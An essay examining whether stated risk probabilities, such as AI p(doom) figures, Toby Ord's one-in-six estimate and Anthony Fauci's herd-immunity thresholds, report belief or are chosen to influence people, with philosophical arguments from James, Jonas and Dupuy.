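# When stated risk estimates serve motivation rather than belief

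## What a stated probability can mean

A risk estimate is a probability that someone attaches to a danger, such as a 70% chance that a hurricane reaches land or a 10% chance that artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction. Listeners usually take the figure as a report of what the speaker believes, but someone who warns of a danger may choose the number to influence what other people do, or what they do themselves, and only secondarily to match the evidence. This is hardest to detect when nobody can compare the figure with a record of past cases, as with probabilities of catastrophe from AI. Researchers collect these probabilities in surveys, and forecasters produce them in tournaments. They became general news in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*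 reports.

A person's credence in something is how probable they think it is, given the evidence they have. Their stated estimate is the probability they say or write. The two can differ because people round, misremember, or answer a slightly different question from the one they were asked. People can also misstate their credence on purpose. Only the speaker has anything like direct access to the credence, so an accusation that the stated estimate differs from it needs separate evidence, such as an admission or a private figure that differs from the public one. A large estimate from someone with an interest in causing alarm is grounds for suspicion, but it isn't enough to show that they believe a different number.

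The economist Tim Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that predictions not only inform decisions but also fill small talk, attract attention and build reputations. He retells a story about Louis XI of France, who was unsettled when his court astrologer accurately predicted a death at court. The king planned to have him executed, but first asked the astrologer to predict his own death. The astrologer's answer, that he would die three days before the king, should not be read as a considered estimate.

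### Credence without a frequency

If a forecaster says "70% chance of rain" on a hundred different days and it rains on about seventy of them, the forecaster is well calibrated, and the 70% corresponds to something anyone can count. A probability of human extinction can't be checked this way, because extinction can happen at most once and nobody would be left to record it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague experts is to tie the forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Harford observes that this is not wholly satisfactory for forecasts of human extinction.

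A credence in a single event still has a meaning. Someone with a 10% credence in extinction regards it as exactly as likely as drawing the one red ball from an urn of ten, and weighs precautions against it accordingly. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, notes that no standard method exists for calculating such a figure, and that each rests on personal judgement about matters such as how fast AI will develop and how capable governments will be. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, has himself given a figure of 10% to 20% but still calls anyone's figure a "wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

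Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a percentage sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim without data behind it. This is a fair complaint about how audiences hear the figure, but a weaker one against stating it. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who put numbers on threats to humanity in *The Precipice* (2020), defended doing so in an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. He thought it almost irresponsible to write a whole book on the subject in words like "serious", which could describe a one-in-a-million risk or a far higher one.

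For some dangers, past survival provides a little data. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2,000 centuries. Ord argues that if natural causes had carried a 1% risk of extinction in each century, humanity would almost certainly not be here, since the chance of surviving them all would be about two in a billion (0.99^2000). Natural risk must therefore be well below 1% per century. The argument doesn't put a similar limit on the risk from dangers that people have only recently begun to create, including AI.

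Nobody can mark a single credence right or wrong afterwards. If someone puts the risk of catastrophe this century at 10% and the century passes safely, that is the outcome they thought likely. A reader commenting on *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a forum essay by a user called MichaelA, suggests testing a forecaster's calibration on other events and hoping that it carries over. This is sensible, but it depends mostly on whether calibration does carry over.

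The same percentage can also rest on very different amounts of knowledge. Axios reports that inside AI companies, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside hear it as they would a one-in-ten chance that their plane will crash. Both are credences of 10%, but the one based mostly on ignorance should change a lot when evidence arrives.

### What counts as doom, and by when

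P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three outcomes that speakers often run together. Extinction means that no living human remains. Irreversible civilisational collapse means that humanity has permanently lost the capacity to restore a viable civilisation, though people may still be alive. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over its long-term course and any realistic way of regaining it, which could happen amid prosperity. Someone could honestly give 3% for extinction and 30% for disempowerment, and might answer a question about p(doom) with either number. According to the forum post *Quick polls on AGI doom*, many longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future) would count disempowerment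 as a catastrophe even if human welfare rose rapidly under it.

People also differ in which causes they include in a risk estimate. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a reply to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a p(doom) of 2.6%. That figure covers only misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, killing or disempowering everyone. The writer gives a separate credence of about 8% to AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, so the 2.6% is about a quarter of the total risk the writer estimates.

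The period an estimate covers can change just as easily. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's figure for "the next decade" and a few lines later describes it as the chance of destruction by 2030. Ord dates a catastrophe to the point when people can no longer prevent it, even if the deaths come generations later. An existential catastrophe could therefore happen within a given century even if hardly anyone had died from it by the century's end.

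### Four statements that sound alike

Suppose an engineer inspects an old dam above a town. She thinks it has a 30% chance of failing within ten years if nobody repairs it, and a 5% chance if the town council pays for repairs. When someone asks her simply how likely the dam is to fail, she says 12%. All three figures are honest, and together they imply a fourth. Let q be her credence that the council will pay. Then

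0.30 × (1 − q) + 0.05 × q = 0.12

which gives q = 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72. By saying 12% she has forecast, without mentioning it, a 72% chance that the council acts. A colleague who agrees with every detail of her inspection but gives the council only a 20% chance of paying will say 25%. To an outsider the two engineers seem to disagree about the dam, when in fact they disagree about the council.

She gives 12% as her credence after taking everything into account, including what people will probably do. The 30% and the 5% are conditional forecasts, each for a stated course of action. She can give both without saying which course she expects the town to take.

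Now suppose she believes 12% and tells the council 40%, because she has noticed that councillors ignore anything below a third. This is an estimate given for effect, which is one the speaker chooses at least partly for what it will make people do. Such an estimate can also be too low, as when an official who believes 12% says 2% to keep the town calm. A less blatant version is to say "30%" and leave out "if nobody repairs it". She does believe that conditional figure, but her listeners are left with a number she would not have given if they had asked her how likely the dam was to fail.

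People also adopt beliefs to keep themselves going. After three years of petitions, the engineer is close to giving up, and she comes to believe that the council is nearly certain to pay because she could not carry on otherwise. Her credence that the dam will fail drops to 8%, which implies an 88% chance of action. She is sincere when she says 8%, and any fault lies in how she arrived at that credence. Someone else might hold on to a frighteningly high number because it keeps them working. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when a person reaches such a conclusion partly because they want it, but believes they are following the evidence. Other people do it knowingly, to manage their own motivation.

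Motive can act even earlier, by affecting what people let themselves think about. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) admits that he resisted the subject because believing in a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years would have brought moral responsibilities he preferred to avoid. He compares this to never having read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after hearing that nobody could read it without becoming a vegetarian. This is one person's recollection, and it is more about avoiding a belief than adopting one. But Gowers is describing his own motive, which makes his account better evidence than an outsider's guess.

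### Ord's one in six

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* puts the total probability of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. AI has the largest share, at one in ten. Ord bases the AI estimate on a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that, if they do, humanity loses control of its future.

Ord's total of one in six already includes the response he expects from humanity. He told Wiblin and colleagues that it was "not a business as usual estimate". If the world carried on mostly ignoring these risks, his guess would be about one in three, and a really determined effort could remove almost all of the risk. He pictures Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which people will probably take out. If we treat this like the dam, with a risk of one in three under neglect and nearly zero under full effort,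 one in six implies an even chance of full effort. But the figure fits equally well with near-certainty of a partial effort, which is closer to Ord's picture, so readers can't tell from the figure alone which he expected.

Ord leads with the all-things-considered figure because that is what a probability normally means. "Business as usual" is harder to define, since it might mean that effort stays at its present level or that it keeps growing on its present trend. Ord concedes that an estimate is also problematic if it depends on whether people follow his advice, and even suggests that the business-as-usual figure of one in three should perhaps be the headline. He had this more alarming figure available and did not lead with it, which counts somewhat in favour of reading his estimate as a plain report of credence, though a smaller number may sometimes persuade better.

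Ord's estimates are sometimes misdescribed. In the interview, Wiblin introduced them as chances of human extinction, but Ord was estimating the chance of existential catastrophe, which, as MichaelA's essay explains, also includes a collapse or dystopia from which humanity cannot recover. The 2025 paper *The Economics of p(doom)* restates the one in six as the probability of human extinction by 2100, which changes both the outcome and the date. Ord also cautioned that each entry in the table could easily be three times too low or too high. For AI, that gives a range of about 3% to 30%, and MichaelA suspects that even this understates the uncertainty.

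### The audience test

To sort these cases, it helps to ask whether the number would change if the audience's likely reaction changed but the evidence stayed the same. Suppose the engineer who told the council 40% learns that councillors listen to small figures and panic at large ones. If she then changes her estimate to 15% without any new evidence, she chose the 40% at least partly for its effect. When a belief keeps someone going, the speaker is also the audience, and the test is whether she would still think 8% if her energy no longer depended on it.

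The test works best on conditional forecasts. The chance that an unrepaired dam fails does not depend on how councillors take the news, so a forecast of "30% if nobody repairs it" is suspect if it changes with their mood. All-things-considered estimates are harder to test because they depend partly on what the audience will do, so news about the audience is evidence. Ord's estimate of one in six ought to rise towards one in three if Ord learned that nobody would heed such warnings. The figure would then have changed with the audience's reaction even though Ord was only reporting a credence. A forecaster with wide influence may even have to look for a fixed point, a forecast that is still correct after people have heard it and responded.

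The direction in which the engineer's figure changes can help show whether she is reporting her credence or trying to get repairs made. Suppose the council becomes more willing to act on warnings, so that the chance of repair rises from 72% to 90%. Her overall figure should fall to 7.5% if she is reporting her credence. But if she wants repairs and sees that a stronger warning will now get them, she has a reason to raise the figure.

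Speakers seldom explain why a risk estimate changed, but Ord did so for climate change in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024. He attributed the fall in risk partly to action, since people had lowered emissions from what they would otherwise have been, and partly to learning. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had narrowed its likely range for the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide causes, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Ord gave no new probabilities because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none had changed by that much. The audience test is hard to apply to figures this coarse.

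A number that fails the test may still be right. The engineer may say 40% purely to frighten the council, when a full survey of the dam would also put the risk at 40% or higher. Once her listeners learn why she chose the figure, they lose one reason to believe it, which is that a knowledgeable person sincerely holds it. The inspection reports still support the figure as much or as little as they did before.

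## Recorded cases of numbers chosen for their effect

The best evidence that someone chose a figure for its effect is their own admission. A figure that changes with the audience's mood is weaker evidence, since the science may have changed at the same time. The weakest evidence is that the speaker stood to gain, which is true of almost anyone who talks about a danger for a living. Anthony Fauci's statements about COVID-19 in 2020 include both an admission and a figure that changed. For AI, nearly all the evidence is about who stands to gain.

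### Fauci's herd-immunity figures

A population reaches herd immunity when enough people are immune to a disease that it can't keep spreading. Suppose each infected person would infect R₀ others if nobody were immune. If a fraction p of the population is immune, each infects only R₀ × (1 − p), which falls below one when p exceeds 1 − 1/R₀. An R₀ of 3 gives a threshold of about 67%, and an R₀ of 5 gives 80%. The threshold is a share of the population rather than a probability, but an official can still state a different value from the one they believe. The formula doesn't include opinion polls, so a stated threshold that rises and falls with them is suspect.

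In *How much herd immunity is enough* (2020), the New York Times reporter Donald G. McNeil Jr. traced the rise in the herd immunity threshold given by Fauci, then director of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. Early in the pandemic Fauci gave the same 60–70% as most experts. In late November he began saying 70–75% in television interviews, and in mid-December he told CNBC "75, 80, 85%". When McNeil telephoned him the next day, Fauci acknowledged that he had been raising the figure slowly but deliberately, partly because of new science and partly because he sensed that the country was ready to hear what he really thought.

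He said he had given 70–75% when polls showed only about half of Americans willing to take a vaccine. When newer surveys put the share at 60% or more, he thought "I can nudge this up a bit" and went to 80–85%. The dates fit his account, since CNN (2020) reported a poll result of 60% on 4 December, shortly before he raised his estimate.

There was a scientific case for a higher threshold. A defence of Fauci published by PLOS, a publisher of scientific journals, points out that more transmissible variants raise R₀ and therefore the threshold, and concludes that he was not being evasive. One such variant had just appeared in Britain. But other reasons for thinking 60–70% too low were probably months old by then. Chinese scientists had undercounted the victims of the first wave, and according to McNeil it took about two months to be certain that many people without symptoms had spread the virus.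 One could still attribute the whole rise to science if Fauci had never mentioned the polls, but that is hard to maintain after the interview, as *And We Should Trust You Now, Dr. Fauci, Because …?*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, pointed out at the time.

McNeil's account suggests that each time Fauci raised the number, he moved closer to his real view, which was that it might take close to 90% immunity to stop the virus. He had given the earlier estimate of 70–75% for its effect, and the later increase only partly corrected it. In December he was still holding back. He put the real range at 70–90% but added "I'm not going to say 90%", because that might discourage people. Several polls suggested that about 20% of Americans would refuse any vaccine, which would have put a 90% threshold out of reach.

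The range of 70–90% allows a milder reading. If Fauci thought any value in it was possible, then 70–75% was the bottom of an honest range and 80–85% was slightly above the middle. He would never have told an outright falsehood, but he would have used polls to choose which part of the range to tell the public. People who heard "70 to 75" could not have known that he considered 90% possible. On either reading, he gave a lower number to encourage people.

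Fauci could also have declined to give a number, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did when it wrote on its website that "experts do not know". Katherine O'Brien, the World Health Organization's director of immunisation, told McNeil that she thought 60–70% was too low but would not name a better range. Fauci's figures did have some expert support. The Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch agreed that the threshold could be 85% or higher, but stressed that this too was a guess.

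On 27 December 2020, Dana Bash asked Fauci on CNN's *State of the Union* why he hadn't been straight with Americans from the start. He replied that it was not a matter of being straight or not, because the figures were "pure estimates". He explained that he had reached 85% by comparing COVID-19 with measles, which starts to break through when vaccination falls below 90% of a population. COVID-19 is less contagious, so its threshold should be a little under 90%. This is a reasonable argument for 85%, but it doesn't explain why he had said 70–75% a month earlier, when everything he said about measles was already true.

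Bash then asked directly whether he had based the figure on polling and on what people could accept. "No, I mean, it's a bit of that," Fauci said, and added that he wanted to encourage people to get vaccinated. He called the number a "guesstimate" within a range of 70–85%. KTVU's *Fauci claims herd immunity numbers were 'guestimates,' settles on 75-80%* leaves out this partial admission and says he based his numbers on measles and "not polling". It also quotes him as calling 75–80% a reasonable estimate, where the CNN transcript has 70–85%. The transcript is a rush version and may contain errors, but KTVU probably combined the two exchanges, since 75–80% appears in the transcript as Bash's summary of his position, to which he answered "Right".

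In 2021 Fauci stopped using the threshold. The Daily Beast's *Dr. Fauci Shouldn’t Have Publicly Dismissed Herd Immunity* quotes him explaining that people had come to think infections would never fall until the country reached "this mystical level of herd immunity". The target he had adjusted to keep people hopeful had led some of them to think that lower levels of immunity were useless. Lipsitch had told McNeil the previous December that this was wrong, since vaccinating those most at risk would make COVID-19 a milder disease long before transmission stopped.

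### Being effective and being honest

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider's 1989 remark to *Discover* magazine is probably the most quoted one about scientists and alarm, though it contains no number. He said scientists are bound to tell the whole truth, including "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts", but as human beings they also want to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change, which takes public support and therefore media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios," he said, and make dramatic statements with little mention of doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. Each scientist had to decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest, and he added, "I hope that means being both."

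Critics almost always leave out that last sentence and the phrase "double ethical bind", as Schneider complained in a 1996 reply in the newsletter of the American Physical Society. The economist Julian Simon had gone further and falsely quoted Schneider as saying that scientists should "consider stretching the truth". Simon told the editor that the line was false, but only after the issue had gone to print. *The Economist* had shortened the genuine quotation. Its version, reproduced in *Sorry Stephen* (Loder, 2010), begins after the sentence about telling the whole truth and replaces the mention of the double bind with an ellipsis.

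With those sentences restored, Schneider is describing a dilemma and hoping to escape it, so the remark is poor evidence that he favoured exaggeration. It still isn't entirely innocent, because he includes himself among those who "have to" leave out doubts to get coverage. Schneider explained in 1996 that he had been expressing disdain for communicating in soundbites. He had a reputation to defend by then, but he had also proposed remedies. One was to use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty. Another was to back up short statements with articles and books that included the caveats. He also urged scientists who offer probabilities to make clear which are subjective and what they are based on.

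In the quotation, Schneider acknowledges the pressure to leave things out, but it doesn't show that he ever changed a probability for effect. Omissions can mislead an audience just as well. The engineer who says "30%" and omits "if nobody repairs it" has given in to the same pressure.

### What AI leaders have said about their numbers

No AI leader or researcher seems to have openly justified a risk figure by what it would make people do, as Fauci did. No prominent case has surfaced, though an old interview or podcast may well contain one.

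In June 2025 the podcaster Lex Fridman told Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, that his own p(doom) was about 10% and asked for Pichai's. Pichai gave no number, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, though his reply can sound like an example of one chosen for its effect. He said that humanity is very hard to unite behind one goal, but that if p(doom) is actually high, he expects all of humanity to unite at some point to prevent catastrophe. He called this a "self-modulating aspect", which PPC Land's *Google CEO addresses AI doom scenarios with self-modulating safety theory* (2025) recast as a safety mechanism.

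The wording of Pichai's conclusion is uncertain. Windows Central's *Google CEO claims the probability of AI causing existential doom* quotes him as optimistic, "but ... the underlying risk is actually pretty high". The podcast's transcript, which carries a warning that it may contain errors, gives the passage twice. In the body of the interview, he says that he is optimistic, that he thinks the underlying risk is "actually pretty high", and that he has faith in humanity to rise to it. In the excerpt at the top, he says his optimism "doesn't mean I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high", which is nearly the opposite. The press quotation has an ellipsis where the excerpt has "that doesn't mean I think". Only the recording can settle which version is right, but the one in the body makes more sense, because he goes straight on to say "but I have a lot of faith in humanity", which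 is a contrast only if the risk is high.

On either wording, Pichai is forecasting that people will be more likely to act against a danger the worse it looks. If so, a technology that is more dangerous if ignored can carry less overall risk. Suppose one technology carries a 40% risk if everyone ignores it, but is so frightening that there is a 90% chance of a determined response, which would cut the risk to 2%. Its overall risk is about 6%. Another technology with a 10% risk if ignored might have only a 20% chance of provoking the same response, and its overall risk would be about 8%.

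Pichai may be too hopeful that humanity would rally against the danger, since people would have to recognise it in time and agree on what to do. But he doesn't recommend stating a high number to bring this about, and someone trying to rally humanity would be unlikely to say he expected it to rally anyway. As the head of a company that sells AI, he has an interest in sounding optimistic, but he didn't state an estimate, and there is no sign that he adjusted one to suit that interest.

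Elon Musk, who calls himself "pathologically optimistic", seems a more promising candidate. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance*, reports that Musk told a summit in Riyadh that AI was "most likely going to be great", with a chance of perhaps 10–20% "that it goes bad". He gave no reason related to effort or morale. The article mentions his optimism alongside the ambitious deadlines he sets at Tesla and has often failed to meet. Calling himself an optimist describes his temperament and doesn't amount to saying that he picks numbers to motivate people, though such deadlines could keep engineers working hard. His company xAI was reportedly seeking funds at a valuation of about $40 billion at the time, so a cynic could read "most likely great" as reassurance for investors, or the 10–20% as a boast about how powerful the product would be.

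### Hubinger's 10%

This kind of suspicion became a public dispute in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, backed Coxon in the X post that gave his own figure of more than 10%. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote. The post came a few weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Axios reported that many people saw the post as either a communications disaster or calculated "fear marketing".

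Reports differ on what the figure covers. In *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, Maxwell (2026) writes that Hubinger considered current risks low and that the 10% applied to a future "without proper safeguards". Axios doesn't mention this condition. If Maxwell is right, the figure is a conditional forecast, like the engineer's 30% for an unrepaired dam, and Hubinger's overall credence could be lower.

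The charge of salesmanship came partly from the left. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders who warn of extinction mean that their own work is maximally important and demands unprecedented investment. The technology critic Paris Marx similarly argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that predictions of disaster generate press and impress investors. Both may be right about who benefits, but that leaves open whether Hubinger would have given a different figure if Anthropic had not been about to sell shares.

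Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, makes a more careful version of this argument in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*. He accepts that the risks can be real and argues that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, "intentional or not". A buyer may infer that software capable of ending civilisation can also handle routine tasks such as email. Serazio could be right even if Hubinger's number exactly matched what he believed, because an estimate can work as advertising without being given for that purpose.

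Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, calls it "wildly irresponsible" to publish an AI existential risk estimate with no data, model or observations behind it, and endorses Bryan Cantrill's complaint that technologists are spreading fear. But Gold describes these numbers as "subjective credences" and accuses Hubinger of lending an expert's authority to a guess. That accusation makes most sense if the guess is sincere.

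What people gave up is better evidence of sincerity than Hubinger's word "earnestly", which someone trying to spread fear would also use. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Coxon left two months before his equity would have vested and said he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, though this could have cost him $2 million in equity. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that he puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. These sacrifices support Hubinger's claim about what AI researchers believe, but he still works at Anthropic, so they don't rule out that he adjusted his own figure for effect.

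The beliefs also predate the companies. Alexander points to a 62-page record of a discussion from October 2013 in which Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, debated strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others worried about superintelligence. At the time, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, and Amodei did not work in technology. Goedecke notes in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that Yudkowsky has been publishing papers on the danger since at least 2008. Goedecke's account is useful because he has followed these circles for years and is inclined to find the extinction scenarios too silly to believe. Marketing can't explain warnings made before there was anything to market, though it might explain why companies now repeat them more loudly.

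An interest in selling AI also doesn't predict any particular number. Amodei told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Axios reports that Yann LeCun, who also runs an AI company, considers AI doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". A critic can explain Amodei's figure as hype and LeCun's as reassurance, but could also have explained the reverse. It also isn't clear whether a high or a low estimate would serve Anthropic's interest. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning superintelligence, which would hurt Anthropic far more than a little publicity would help it, and vivid warnings from its own staff make such a ban more likely.

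All this makes it very probable that Hubinger believes AI could kill everyone, but it is much weaker evidence about how likely he thinks that is. He could truthfully say "more than 10%" with a credence of 11% or 60%. If his credence is much higher than 10%, he may even have chosen the mildest figure he could honestly give. His critics have not produced a private estimate that differs from the public one. Even a sincere estimate could be subtly influenced by motive, because experiments on self-persuasion have found that people can come to believe what it suits them to say.

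### A reason not to look

The accusations against Hubinger are about motives for stating a high number. Gowers, by contrast, admits that he was reluctant to reach a high estimate because he feared the duties it would bring. He doubted that he could look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face if he believed the risk was high and wasn't making a big effort to reduce it. Climate change remained his "anxiety of choice". He also put off reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's book about the danger, until another mathematician handed him a copy at a conference dinner, and he then finished it within 24 hours.

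Gowers decided that he ought to think harder about AI safety after Jacob Tsimerman asked him to join the advisory panel of a new institute. Tsimerman had just won a Fields Medal and was giving up mathematical research to work on AI safety. Gowers now says that his earlier arguments against the risk were the first ones that come to anyone's mind, and that people who had studied the question had answered them long before. He had used those arguments in a three-hour recorded conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025, which was never released.

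Gowers doesn't say that he ever understated a probability. If someone had asked for his p(doom) in those years, he could have answered honestly, and his wish to avoid the duties would still have affected the number through what he had chosen not to read. He wrote about this only after he had stopped avoiding the subject, and people who still avoid it have little reason to record that they do.

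## Arguments for and against choosing a number for its effect

The engineer's colleague, who gives the council only a 20% chance of paying for repairs, puts the overall risk to the dam at 25%. Suppose a warning of 40% would frighten the councillors enough to raise the chance of repairs to 90%. The risk would then fall to

0.30 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.075

so one false number would have removed 70% of the danger. Anyone who objects to estimates given for effect has to explain what is wrong with this one. Philosophers have mostly argued about a neighbouring question, whether a benefit can justify a belief, and only some of their arguments carry over to what people say.

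### Beliefs that help make themselves true

In a passage that Lee quotes in *Self-Verifying Beliefs*, the American philosopher William James imagined a climber in the Alps who can escape only by making a terrible leap. The climber has never tried such a jump and has no evidence that he can make it. If he is confident, his confidence steadies his feet and he may get across. But if he has just read "The Ethics of Belief", an essay by the mathematician W. K. Clifford against believing without evidence, he hesitates until he is exhausted, jumps in despair and falls.

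In *The Will to Believe* (1897), James used cases like this to defend belief ahead of the evidence "where faith in a fact can help create the fact", and he thought it insane to condemn such belief. In his example, a few robbers can loot a whole train of brave passengers because the robbers count on one another, while each passenger expects to be shot if he resists alone. If the passengers believed that everyone would resist together, they would do so, and nobody would try to rob trains.

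James defended believing without sufficient evidence only when the evidence cannot settle the question and the choice is what he called a genuine option. Both answers must seem possible to the person choosing, the choice must be unavoidable, and it must matter a great deal. A belief's being pleasant is not enough. Clifford demanded that people wait for evidence. James replied that we have two separate aims, to believe truths and to avoid errors, and that someone who always waits puts the second aim first out of a feeling, the fear of being duped.

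The case for choosing a belief for its effect is hard to answer when James's climber is given numbers. Suppose he has a 40% chance of surviving the leap if he is afraid and a 70% chance if he is confident. Either estimate would be accurate if he believed it, because each belief produces the chance it describes. Evidence about jumping can't settle which to believe, so he may as well choose the one that gives him the better chance of surviving. Whether optimism raises effort is a separate question for experiments, but even if it does, this justifies a belief of 70%, not certainty. If he would have an 80% chance by waiting for a rescue party, feeling certain would lead him to jump when a belief of 70% would have led him to wait. James avoided this problem by making the leap the only way out.

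The same limit applies to the engineer who, because she couldn't carry on otherwise, came to think the council was nearly certain to pay. If her hope leads her to resume petitioning, and this raises the chance of payment from 72% to 80%, the risk to the dam falls from 12% to 10%. That is closer to the 8% she believes, but still above it.

James's argument is much less useful to someone who wants to raise an alarm. His examples are all beliefs that come true because people hold them. A person who overstates a danger hopes that people will respond and prevent it, so the statement can't be justified by coming true. James also limited his argument to facts that depend on us. In dealing with nature, he wrote, "we obviously are recorders, not makers, of the truth", and he recommended a sceptical balance there. The chance that an unrepaired dam fails is a fact about nature. At most, James would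 let the engineer's hopes affect her forecast of what the council will do.

### Heeding the worse forecast

The philosopher Hans Jonas defended alarm. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, he proposed a rule for judging powerful technologies, to "give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss". *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) explains that he proposed it because the stakes are enormous and our ability to predict is poor. The rule rests on a principle that Jonas offered as an axiom, that nobody may ever gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole. He also thought that people have to cultivate fear for distant generations deliberately, since it doesn't arise by itself as the fear of a violent death does.

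Jonas's rule concerns which forecasts to act on and does not require changing them. If a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 1,000, it is worth taking whenever the danger is more likely than one in a thousand. Someone who accepts this does not need to inflate the probability, because even a small one can justify the precaution. Inflating it counts the severity of the disaster twice, once in the probability and again in the decision.

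Double counting does harm when dangers compete. Imagine that the town can afford only one repair, and that a bridge failure would be as deadly as a dam failure. The engineer believes the dam has a 12% chance of failing but reports 40%. The bridge inspector honestly reports a 20% chance for the bridge. The council repairs the dam and leaves the more dangerous bridge unrepaired. Harford similarly complains that talk of AI doom has drawn attention away from nuclear war, pandemics and financial collapse. The rule also gives no guidance when both sides have a prophecy of doom, as when abandoning nuclear power would mean burning more coal.

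Jonas considered outright deception. He wrote that a "dangerous game of mass deception", Plato's noble lie, might one day be all that politics had left to offer if people would not give up their comforts. But he also hoped that "the grim truth can also inspire", and not only the few. Dinneen reads his remarks on lying and benevolent tyranny as warnings, meant to make people change before anyone needs such methods. On this reading, Jonas's method lies between the noble lie and the grim truth, since it presents a frightening scenario that might happen. This deceives nobody as long as the audience knows it is a scenario. Dinneen concedes that public discussion may blur the worst case into the truth. With a number, leaving out the words "if nothing is done" is enough to cause this.

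Jonas also thought it unjust to mock people who raised an alarm when the disaster then failed to arrive, because their warning may have prevented it. This is fair to anyone who honestly warned what would happen if nobody acted, and strictly speaking they weren't wrong. But someone who made the number up can use the same defence. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a forum post from 2025, points out that this defence is available to supporters of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. If its predictions fail, they could say that publishing the scenario stopped it from coming true, and carry on as before.

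### Catastrophe as fate

Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French philosopher who builds on Jonas, thinks warnings fail for a different reason. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, he argues that people often know a disaster is coming and still can't believe it, so more information won't help. He retells a parable by Günther Anders in which Noah, tired of being ignored, puts on mourning clothes and tells the crowd that they are the dead, and that the flood happened tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to Noah's workshop and says, "Let me help you build an ark, so that it may become false."

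Most people picture the future as a set of branching paths, where a disaster they avert is a path not taken. Dupuy thinks this makes the disaster too easy to treat as a mere possibility. He wants people to see it as part of a fixed future, as real as the past. This creates a paradox, because if Noah's flood is fixed, building an ark to prevent it is pointless, and if people do prevent it, his prophecy was false.

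Dupuy (2020), in *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur*, points out that ordinary warnings avoid the paradox. The French traffic service Bison Futé announces the jams that will occur if drivers keep to their plans, and nobody calls it a false prophet when drivers leave earlier and the roads stay clear. A prophet claims to announce the one future that will happen. To be right, he must look for a fixed point, a future that will still happen after his listeners respond to the prophecy. The prophet of doom has a harder task, because he must look for a fixed point where hearing the prophecy makes people prevent what it foretells.

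Dupuy's answer is to announce a future in which the catastrophe and its avoidance are superimposed. The catastrophe is needed to deter people, and its avoidance to preserve hope. The catastrophe should be given as little weight as possible, and only infinitesimal weight for something like nuclear war. He takes as his model the near misses of the Cold War, when nuclear war almost broke out dozens of times. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, concluded that we had simply been lucky. Dupuy suggests that the near misses may have protected people by keeping them from growing complacent.

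Dupuy calls it absurd to believe that catastrophe is certain, and complains that readers often attribute this idea to him. In his terms, an event becomes necessary only once it has happened, just as a tragedy seems fated afterwards even though it might not have occurred. He attacks the French "collapsologists" for missing this, among them Yves Cochet, who declared the collapse of world society certain by about 2030. Telling people that disaster is certain discourages them from acting as much as telling them that everything will be fine.

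Dupuy's scheme offers little to someone who has to state a number, because he says that the weight on the catastrophe isn't a probability. If we read it as one anyway, the doomsayer's figure is far below Ord's one in six. It is also unclear why a vanishing weight should frighten anyone. The near misses of the Cold War were frightening because the danger was large. Conditional forecasts like Bison Futé's avoid the paradox without a new theory of time, so the case for Dupuy's scheme depends on his claim that such forecasts leave people unmoved. His evidence is that people ignored climate scientists for decades, but they might have ignored his prophet too.

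### A false deadline for one's own use

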